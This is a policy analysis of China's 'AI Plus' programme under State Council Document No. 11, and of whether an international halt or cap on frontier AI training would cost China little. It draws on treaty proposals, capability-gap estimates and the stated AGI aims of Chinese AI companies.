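# China's AI Plus plan and what a halt to frontier AI training would cost China

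## What would a frontier training halt stop, and why might it cost China little?

AI Plus (AI+) is a Chinese state programme to bring artificial intelligence into industry, science, consumption, public services and government. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in its Document No. 11 of August 2025. The programme is mainly about diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, households and government, including the changes people must make to how they work before they benefit from it. Much of the international argument about AI is instead about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time, and whether governments should stop companies from building stronger ones. A frontier training halt would be an agreement, binding on all countries, to stop training models more capable than existing ones, which would stay in use.

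Some analysts reason that if China is betting on wide use of the models it has, it would lose little from a worldwide halt to training better ones. How far that holds depends first on what a halt would stop.

### From pretraining to inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is trained in two phases. In pretraining, a developer runs trillions of words of text through the model, which predicts each successive word fragment, or token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes a great deal of computing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining a model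 with 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Post-training is further training of an existing model to improve its skills or fit it to a task. It uses less data than the initial training, and the data is more carefully selected, such as worked solutions, human ratings, a hospital's records or a steelmaker's fault logs. Developers also use post-training to teach models to reason through hard problems, so it can make a model more capable as well as adapt it to a task. The next stage, inference, is running the trained model to do work. A single query costs very little compared with training, but the total cost grows with the number of users.

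Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, matters a good deal in China because developers there have less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI together. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one distillation project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a cheaper model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Distillation can preserve selected skills in a small, cheap model, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model does. The Shanghai researchers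 warned that relying heavily on it leaves a developer waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Those breakthroughs would stop coming under a worldwide halt.

### A freeze, a cap and a slowdown

The simplest halt to describe is a freeze at today's capability, which would bar developers from training any model stronger than the best one in existence. A country that is behind could still catch up. The freeze would be hard to enforce because developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, when it already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that no reliable method predicts when dangerous capabilities will appear.

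The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. They propose a numerical cap on training compute, which inspectors can check because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. Their full treaty text would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring from a coalition of states led by the United States and China, while smaller runs would need neither.

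Developers already train models above this cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the treaty, a Chinese company could keep running DeepSeek-R1 but could not train another model on that scale. A cap alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. After three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general models, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Its authors expect the halt to last until the safety problems are solved, which could take decades.

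Other drafts are far looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, at 10²⁵ in one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10²⁷ in the other two. At 10²⁷, a developer working at DeepSeek-R1's scale could make its training runs 250 times larger before the ban applied, although both of those proposals call for licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft that borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold. So a compute cap could require developers to shrink their training runs, or it could be set so high that most Chinese developers would not reach it for some time.

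For a programme like AI Plus, the treatment of post-training may matter more than the headline compute threshold, since post-training is how a firm fits a model to its own data. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should count pretraining alone or post-training and inference too, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. The MIRI draft has a separate post-training ceiling, which *How to Catch a GPU* lists as 10²³ FLOP. That leaves ample room for industrial use. Even if each of the Shanghai project's 10,750 examples ran to 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 72-billion-parameter model would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one four-thousandth of the ceiling. The ceiling would restrict the heavy post-training that leading developers use to improve a model's general reasoning.

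The MIRI draft would keep inference legal, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. A Chinese ministry could keep its AI services, but there would be inspectors in the data centre that runs them.

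Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier improvement without halting it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for it in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. Anthropic committed itself to the first. Amodei hopes pacing would provide perhaps "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Beijing rejected American calls to slow down in late 2026, but because those calls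 were for something milder than the halt considered here, the rejection is limited evidence of how Beijing would respond to a halt.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

On most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's institute, found smaller gaps on hacking tasks, of four and five months for two Chinese models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place in a test of front-end coding, the building of the visible parts of websites. But The Decoder reported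 that it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test, where some American models came close to 90, so the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was too strong. The newest estimate, of 4 December 2026, is about three months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model reached, within 93 days, a level previously associated with a closed American model. It still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index, so three months is better read as the distance to one American model than to the frontier.

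The gap could widen again, to as much as nine months according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. One reason is that American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Another is a US rule that since 19 November has required licences aimed at keeping Chinese firms from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in third countries. The Chinese developer Z.AI has already missed the planned November release of its next flagship, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

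The gap also differs between the phases of training. In *On Kimi K3*, the American commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be about six months behind overall, closer in post-training and farther behind in pretraining. This is one writer's estimate, but if it is right, a strict compute cap would stop the kind of training in which China is weaker. The cap would also let American companies keep the large models they have already pretrained, while barring Chinese developers from matching them through scale alone.

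### The argument and its missing step

The case that a halt would be cheap for China runs as follows:

1. China's plan rests on using AI models widely, not on building the next frontier model.
2. Existing models hold a large value that China's economy has not yet drawn on.
3. A halt leaves that value available.
4. Therefore a halt costs China little.

The products Chinese companies sell lend some support to the first premise. DW, the German broadcaster, says the companies have put their effort into dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. The Reuters review in AsiaOne found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. But at least some Chinese companies are pursuing the frontier while the state promotes use. Z.AI's flagship model, which is overdue, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and no company would train a model that large just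 to have something good enough for a factory.

The second premise rests on the slow diffusion of AI. A manufacturer that buys access to a model still has to connect it to machines and databases, check its mistakes, retrain staff and decide which decisions to hand over. If that takes five years, a model available today will still be producing new gains in the fifth year, even if no better one has appeared.

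The designs above mostly support the third premise. All of them permit inference, and even the strict MIRI draft leaves room for ordinary industrial fine-tuning. China is also well placed to keep the models it has, because many are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and adapt them. Nobody can recall such a model once it is published. However, the right to run existing models would be worth little to China if it lacked the chips to run them.

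Even if all three premises are true, they show only that much value would remain under a halt, which doesn't establish that the halt would cost China little. The cost is the difference between what China would gain each year if better models kept arriving and what it would gain from existing models, added up over the years the halt lasts. That difference could be large even if China gained a lot from existing models. The conclusion therefore also requires that, for the length of the halt, the pace of adoption limits what China gets out of AI, rather than the quality of the models. That is easy to believe for a two-year halt. But over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, firms would have time to finish adopting existing models, and each further year without better ones would cost more than the last.

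The sum of B minus E is China's forgone gain, the extra output better models would have produced without the halt. "Cost" in the conclusion can also mean relative cost, the change in China's position against a rival. A halt can reduce China's output while improving its relative position. If, for illustration, ten more years of frontier progress would add 5 percent to China's output and 8 percent to America's, a halt would cost China 5 percent of output, which is not little, but leave it closer to the United States than it would otherwise have been. If the percentages were reversed, China would lose output and also fare worse relative to the United States.

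The design of the halt also affects how much China would lose relative to the United States. A freeze at today's capability would let Chinese developers close a gap of several months and then keep them level with the Americans. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would make it much harder for them to close the gap in models, but it would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead. Scher and colleagues list giving up America's technological lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up that lead, which gives Beijing a reason to be wary of it, even if China would forgo almost no gains from a slower frontier.

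## What does the AI Plus plan order?

Most of Document No. 11 is about spreading the use of AI, but the State Council also gave orders about models, chips and computing clusters. A halt to frontier training would make some of those orders harder to carry out. The argument that a halt would cost China little, because China is counting on wide use of AI and not on stronger models, therefore fits most of the plan but not all of it.

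### From Internet Plus to Document No. 11

AI Plus takes its name from Internet Plus, a programme that Premier Li Keqiang announced in March 2015 to bring mobile internet, cloud computing and big data into manufacturing and commerce. His successor, Li Qiang, introduced AI Plus in the March 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's yearly account of government plans to the national legislature. The initiative has been in the report for three years running, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

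The State Council turned the AI Plus slogan into an instruction on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the text as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It is a type of Chinese government document called an "opinion", which sets a direction and leaves the detail to lower levels of government. It is addressed to provincial governments and ministries, not companies, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, coordinates the work. The document contains no budget and no penalty for firms that ignore it. When it mentions companies, it usually uses the verbs "encourage" and "support".

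### Six fields and two percentages

The State Council names six fields and lists measures for each. One from each gives an idea of the range:

- Science and technology: build large models for scientific research, and open datasets for researchers to share.
- Industry: use AI at every stage of a product's life, from design and pilot testing to production and service.
- Consumption: develop "smart terminals", a category that takes in connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables.
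- People's livelihoods: bring AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own, into dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill.
- Governance: use AI in public tenders, both to handle the transactions and to supervise them.
- Global cooperation: help developing countries build up their own AI capabilities, and support the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance.

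In the plan's section on global cooperation, the State Council also calls on countries to assess and respond to the risks of AI applications. It proposes no limit anywhere in the plan on how powerful a model may be.

The document contains only two numerical targets. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have "fully entered" the stage of an intelligent economy and smart society. The State Council does not define an intelligent economy. It says only that its core industries should be growing rapidly by 2027 and that the intelligent economy as a whole should be a major source of growth by 2030.

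The State Council did not say what the 70 percent is a percentage of. It could be people, households, firms or devices, and it could count everyone who owns an AI phone or only those who use its AI functions. In a town where 750 of 1,000 adults own an AI phone and 10 of 100 firms run an agent, an official could truthfully report a penetration rate of 75 percent or of 10 percent. The original Chinese text also has the word *deng*, "and so on", after terminals and agents, so officials may count other products too. The English translation leaves that word out. It also changes "penetration rate" to "adoption rate" between the two years, but the Chinese uses *pujilü* for both, so the change does not mean that officials are to measure something different.

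Foreign accounts often make this sound firmer than it is. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) gives the target as 70 percent AI adoption "across key sectors". The State Council did not write that, and it would be much harder to achieve.

The cost of a halt depends heavily on what Beijing counts toward the targets. If it counts phones and cars, China could come close to both targets with existing models as people replace old devices as usual. If it counts firms that hand real work to agents, meeting the targets might depend on how reliable the models are. Neither percentage measures output or productivity, so China could meet both targets and gain little.

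### Models, chips and open source

The plan follows the six fields with eight supporting measures, numbered 7 to 14. Item 7, which is four sentences long, covers models. It calls for basic research, "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures, and more efficient training and inference. It also calls for models to become better at complex tasks and for the state to set up evaluation systems that promote "effective iterative enhancement of model capabilities". The item sets no benchmark score, model size or deadline, and it makes no comparison with American models. Still, the State Council ordered better models as well as wider use of the ones China has.

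Under a freeze at today's capability, Chinese developers could follow that order only until their models matched the best existing one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict them further, because its limits on research would also cover the more efficient training that item 7 calls for.

In Item 9, which covers compute, the State Council supports "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and the software that makes those chips usable. It also wants faster progress in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", which links thousands of chips to work on one job. Developers need such clusters to pretrain frontier models, but a cloud company can also use one to serve millions of users, and the plan does not state which purpose comes first. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese term for "intelligent compute" covers both training and use. The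 rest of the item is about distributing compute through a national computing network, data centres in the west of the country, where land and power are cheaper, and cloud services that ordinary firms can afford.

Item 11 of the plan covers open source. The State Council wants communities that share models, tools and datasets, and projects with influence abroad. It also wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work and recognise it as an achievement for teachers. But the plan doesn't require companies to publish their models' parameters. China's stock of open-weight models, which is part of its insurance against a halt, therefore depends on developers who may decide to keep their next model closed.

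The other five items are about the conditions for using AI:

- Data (item 8): clearer property rights in data, payment for those who supply it, and support for data labelling and synthetic data.
- Applications (item 10): national pilot bases, common standards, and tolerance for projects that fail.
- Talent (item 12): AI teaching at every level of education, and company shares or stock options to attract and keep specialists.
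- Policy (item 13): long-term investment, government procurement, and new laws and ethical codes.
- Security (item 14): safeguards against hallucinations, bias and models whose workings nobody can inspect, together with risk warnings and an emergency response system.

The document does not mention "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or "superintelligence". The omission may not show indifference to frontier AI, since a government would not necessarily set out its research ambitions in an instruction about adoption.

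### From the cabinet to the firm

Ministries turn the document into plans for their own sectors. The National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration jointly issued the first, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies followed with the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). MIIT posted that plan on 7 January and the same day released another for the industrial internet, the networks that connect machines in factories. Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026) describes the industrial internet plan. In April the Ministry of Education and four other bodies issued the "AI + Education" Action Plan. MIIT added a telecoms plan in June and a software plan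 on 11 September.

| Sector | Lead body | Deadline | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | National Development and Reform Commission | 2027 | At least 5 specialised models, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 uses explored, 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | MIIT | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses, 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
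| Industrial internet | MIIT, as reported by Xinhua | 2028 | Network upgrades at 50,000 or more enterprises |
| Education | Ministry of Education | 2030 | AI education at every stage of schooling, with no adoption rate among the headline aims |
| Software | MIIT, as reported by Xinhua | 2028 | Coding tools and platforms extended to 20,000 firms, 100 benchmark agent applications, at least 5 open-source projects |

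Nearly all these numbers count projects, models or firms. In manufacturing, for example, MIIT sets no target for how capable the three to five general-purpose models for factories should be. A benchmark enterprise is a company that officials pick as an example to others, so MIIT can meet its target by selecting 1,000 of them, whether or not anyone copies them.

The manufacturing plan covers developing AI as well as adopting it. MIIT wants high-end chips for training, and laboratories to study brain-inspired AI and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change. It also wants small models that suit a single industrial task. Two appendices give guidance by industry and by type of firm.

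The software plan is the most recent of the five in the table. Zhang (2026), reporting on its launch for National Business Daily, puts the sector's revenue at 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025. The plan's target is for the new coding tools to "cover" 20,000 software companies above an official size threshold. "Cover" could mean anything from a trial licence to a complete change in how programmers work. MIIT also plans an app store for agents and a library of ready-made skills that developers can add to them. It wants agents that connect to a company's old systems and carry out complex tasks reliably. Software engineers can build the connections, but reliability depends partly on the model.

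Provinces and cities have also set their own targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI development plan for 2026–2030 (2026) repeats the 90 percent rate for 2030 almost word for word, and adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's intelligent economy. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's "AI + Manufacturing" plan (2025) sets a target that is easier to check, which is to have 3,000 manufacturers using AI within three years. The Shanghai plan is dated 11 August 2025, ten days before the State Council signed Document No. 11, so at least some of the local activity now called AI Plus had already begun.

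Cities also put up money. In Shanghai's follow-up measures of July 2026, the commission offers up to 20 million yuan for work on industrial models, coding models and agents, and up to the same amount for turning industrial data, including the know-how of veteran workers, into datasets. MIIT encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers". Under the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's voucher rules, the city pays 20 percent of the computing bill of software firms that build AI agents or digital twins (software copies of physical machines and processes), up to 1 million yuan a year for each firm. A firm reaches that ceiling once it spends 5 million yuan, so the voucher covers a larger share of small companies' bills.

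The state can push harder in the companies it owns. MIIT asks the central state-owned enterprises, which answer to the national government, to go first and to open their operations to large-scale trials. The commission that supervises them has published about 100 exemplary uses of AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. The enterprises have also gathered more than 1,000 datasets and built over 100 models for particular industries. The newspaper gives the example of the steelmaker Baowu, which uses an AI controller to manage a furnace from mixing raw materials to removing slag. The reported gain is tens of millions of yuan a year, a small amount for the world's largest steel producer.

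The State Council devotes a single clause of Document No. 11 to procurement. It wants policies on government funding and purchasing to play their full role, but it sets no quota and names no product. The pilot bases are more concrete. They help firms move from a laboratory demonstration to routine use, when each firm has to find out whether a model works on its own equipment. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the NDRC will keep building them in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. Each base brings together compute, models and data so that firms in an industry can work on common problems and standards without each paying for the whole set-up.

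State bodies push employers in different directions. Lawfare describes a Beijing company that replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system. Liu won in court. Under the ruling, an employer may not dismiss someone simply because AI has taken over the job, and must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post. Document No. 11 also directs officials to assess the risks to employment and soften the effects. A firm that adopts AI as ordered may therefore be unable to quickly cut the labour costs that made adoption attractive.

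### A robot maker in Liuzhou

Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire traced this chain from central policy to the factory in an April 2026 working paper. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning it prioritises using AI across the physical economy, where China already has scale. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises their main case, UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots.

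Beijing treats robots as a strategic sector, and local governments compete to host the companies that build them. The government of Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH to bring it into the local automotive supply chain. UBTECH also got land, nearby suppliers and industrial customers. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly produced its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December.

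Liuzhou acted as a shareholder as well as a regulator, which is what Chen and Rithmire mean by an "investor-state". China has more than 2,000 government guidance funds, through which public bodies take stakes in companies in favoured sectors. So a local official who wants to meet a target from Beijing can buy part of a firm and help it find its first customers.

UBTECH's first Liuzhou robot came off the line two months before the State Council issued Document No. 11, so the document cannot have started the project. The case is better evidence of how such orders generally reach firms than of what AI Plus itself has done. The production figure also doesn't show how much useful work the robots do. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that UBTECH has made some progress but needs much more improvement. Robot hands are still clumsy. A robot on a busy production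 line also has to judge distances and anticipate moving objects in real time, which models trained on text do badly.

One of the best-known examples of China's diffusion strategy therefore needs better models, though not necessarily larger chatbots. A halt that exempts narrow systems, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, might allow some of that work to continue. Chen worries more about overproduction. Several Chinese robot makers have already passed 1,000 units, and Chen thinks the industry could follow the same path as solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices, too many factories and a surge of exports. Targets that count units and projects would do little to prevent that.

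### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities up to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that this was the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. AI Plus is now in the plan, which gives the programme more weight than a State Council opinion could. The part on digital development opens with the call to "deepen and expand" AI Plus (China Electronics News, 2026). In the Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), that part has one chapter on the supply of compute, algorithms and data, a second on using digital and AI technology, and a third on keeping the industry's growth healthy and orderly.

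The same month's work report stayed close to Document No. 11. It called for faster promotion of smart terminals and agents and large-scale commercial use of AI in key industries.

The five-year plan is also more ambitious than the 2025 document about the technology itself. The part on self-reliance in science, which comes just before the part on digital development, has a chapter on original research and core technologies. The government promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a world leader in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) notes that the plan is the first major national policy document to mention AGI. Mentioning AGI does not make it a target, but it does make the term's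 absence from Document No. 11 weak evidence of what Beijing wants in 2026.

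## Has China really chosen wide use over the frontier?

The argument that China would lose little from a halt to frontier training starts from the premise that China is relying on wide use of AI rather than on building the next frontier model. The State Council's orders mostly fit this premise, but the stated aims of several leading Chinese AI companies do not. China may also be concentrating on applications because it is short of advanced chips, in which case its strategy would be a poor guide to how much it values the frontier.

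### The case for a bet on wide use

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that the United States is obsessed with reaching AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

Efficiency means getting more out of scarce chips. One method is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the memory needed to store a 72-billion-parameter model from 144 gigabytes to 36, which fits on a single high-end chip. On adoption, Chinese developers give models away and sell services around them, and their models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration covers cars with voice assistants, robotaxis,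 humanoid robots and phones whose agents can order dinner.

Chan calls this "a fundamentally different bet" on how AI will shape the future. But efficiency is hard to separate from frontier work. A company that halves the compute it needs for a given capability can sell the same model for less or train a stronger one on the chips it has. Chan also notes that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class general models at the same time.

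The AI Plus plan is better evidence that China has bet on wide use. The American analyst Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, observed that the State Council paid relatively little attention to frontier AI and focused on how roughly today's technology could serve the Communist Party's goals. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, made the stronger claim that the plan contained nothing about AGI or chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

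Gong was right about AGI but wrong about chips, since the State Council calls for breakthroughs in chips. Gong added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on adoption. That is a reasonable reading of the plan, but it is a weaker claim than the first premise, because a government can emphasise adoption without giving up the frontier.

Julian Gewirtz, a historian of China and former White House official, has asked whether the public focus on applications might be a cover for a secret AGI effort. Sheehan, who reports the question, thinks nobody can rule it out. But he also expects a plan like AI Plus to be the Party's largest push to mobilise scarce money, chips and talent for AI. That would make it a poor cover, because it would use up chips the secret project needed.

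### Why a state might make that bet

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a theory of national power under which the bet would be sensible. The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses in almost every industry. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce advances new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through many kinds of production.

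In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that a general-purpose technology produces its benefits over decades of adoption, and that most of them go to the country whose ordinary engineers can apply it in the most places. People often assume instead that the leading power will be whichever country dominates the newest industries. Ding's examples include the United States, which overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century by spreading machine production across its industries, although Germany was ahead in chemistry. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States spread computing more widely and kept its overall lead. If AI follows this pattern, a country several months behind at the frontier could still benefit more than its rivals by applying AI more widely.

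American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* also suggests that China's focus on applications may reflect a sincere judgement about where the benefits of AI will fall, though American readers tend to see it as settling for less. Beijing has a domestic reason for that judgement too. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* reports that the share of Chinese people over 60 will rise from about 22 percent to 32.5 percent by 2035, while the leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5 percent a year until then. With fewer workers, China needs more output from each of them, and even a record-breaking model can't raise output until firms use it.

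However, in remarks that Trivium China quotes, Ding says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at pioneering new technologies than at spreading them. Diffusion depends on countless small and medium-sized firms adopting AI for their own commercial reasons, which central planners are badly placed to bring about. China also lacks strong institutions for training ordinary engineers. If Ding is right, AI Plus may be an attempt to repair a weakness, and does not necessarily mean that China has lost interest in the frontier.

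### Does Beijing want AGI?

The fullest case that China is pursuing both comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats frontier research and wide use as "mutually reinforcing, not competing". On this account, deployment brings in money and political support, while frontier breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology.

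Johnson traces this to 2018, when Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones". In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, open up datasets for pretraining and fund research into new paths to AGI. Anhui province and Shanghai started their own programmes. In June 2025 MIIT told its industrial departments to plan general-purpose and industry-specific models together.

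This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state support frontier research. But Johnson goes too far in concluding that AI Plus in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, because even an AI phone might count towards the plan's targets.

The answer also depends a good deal on translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, rather than a system that does one job, such as recognising faces. The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, used the term in spring 2023. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a written debate on the question. The sceptic pointed out that the *People's Daily* had soon explained the term to mean general-purpose AI. MIIT then offered funding for "AGI" projects that included data centres with just 1,024 chips, and put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse.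 ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that the situation was changing fast.

The same term appears in the five-year plan of March 2026, which promises to "explore development paths" for it. Johnson quotes the same Chinese term from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, so Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* is right to treat the 2026 mention as the first of AGI in major national policy only if the term's meaning has changed since 2017. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* makes the same objection. The 2026 plan's wording is cautious. Trivium China suspects that Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to more general AI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*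 concludes that the government is still mainly interested in nearer-term applications.

American Affairs probably has the best description of state policy, which is that the central government has not yet settled on one approach. It tolerates companies that want to reach AGI by scaling up language models, and researchers who think AGI will come from robots and cars that learn by acting in the physical world. It also listens to people who see AI as something like electricity, valuable mostly for its uses. Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, but that Xi sees it as a way to help a huge number of industries. None of this amounts to a decision to do without frontier AI.

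### What the companies want

The companies are more explicit. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions from investors, and a recording later leaked. Liang has not confirmed the transcript that The Low Down translated. In it, he says that DeepSeek's next model should above all help the company build the one after it, and that he sees no ceiling to scaling language models. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leak, reports that Liang calls AGI the "main quest" and considered closing DeepSeek's consumer products last year.

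There was evidence of Liang's aims before the leak, too. A source had told the South China Morning Post that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors and was putting about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the funding round. The whole round raised $7 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Liang said that if technical progress stopped and DeepSeek "froze" where it was, the company could put all its effort into selling access to its models, and that would be enough to support a listed company. So a founder who wants AGI expects the business to survive without further progress. But Liang was describing a worst case to reassure investors, and a company can survive a halt that does its customers great harm.

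Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) has moved further towards the frontier this year. In July its founder, Tang Jie, told staff about a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". Self-training, like Liang's plan to have each model help build the next, is close to what supporters of a halt most want to prevent.

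In June, Tang also predicted that China would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the end of the year, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says the target was Claude Mythos, a related Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. When Elon Musk guessed early 2027, Tang replied, "Won't take that long." In August Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 model had matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, but Tang's forecast was about matching the whole model, not one skill. Z.ai's latest release, GLM-5.4, added image understanding and better coding in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai's next flagship is overdue, so Tang has little time left. Even if the forecast is off by a few months, it makes it hard to believe that Z.ai is content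 with the models it has.

Moonshot AI has been equally open about its aims. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said at a Beijing summit in January that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Six months later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months.

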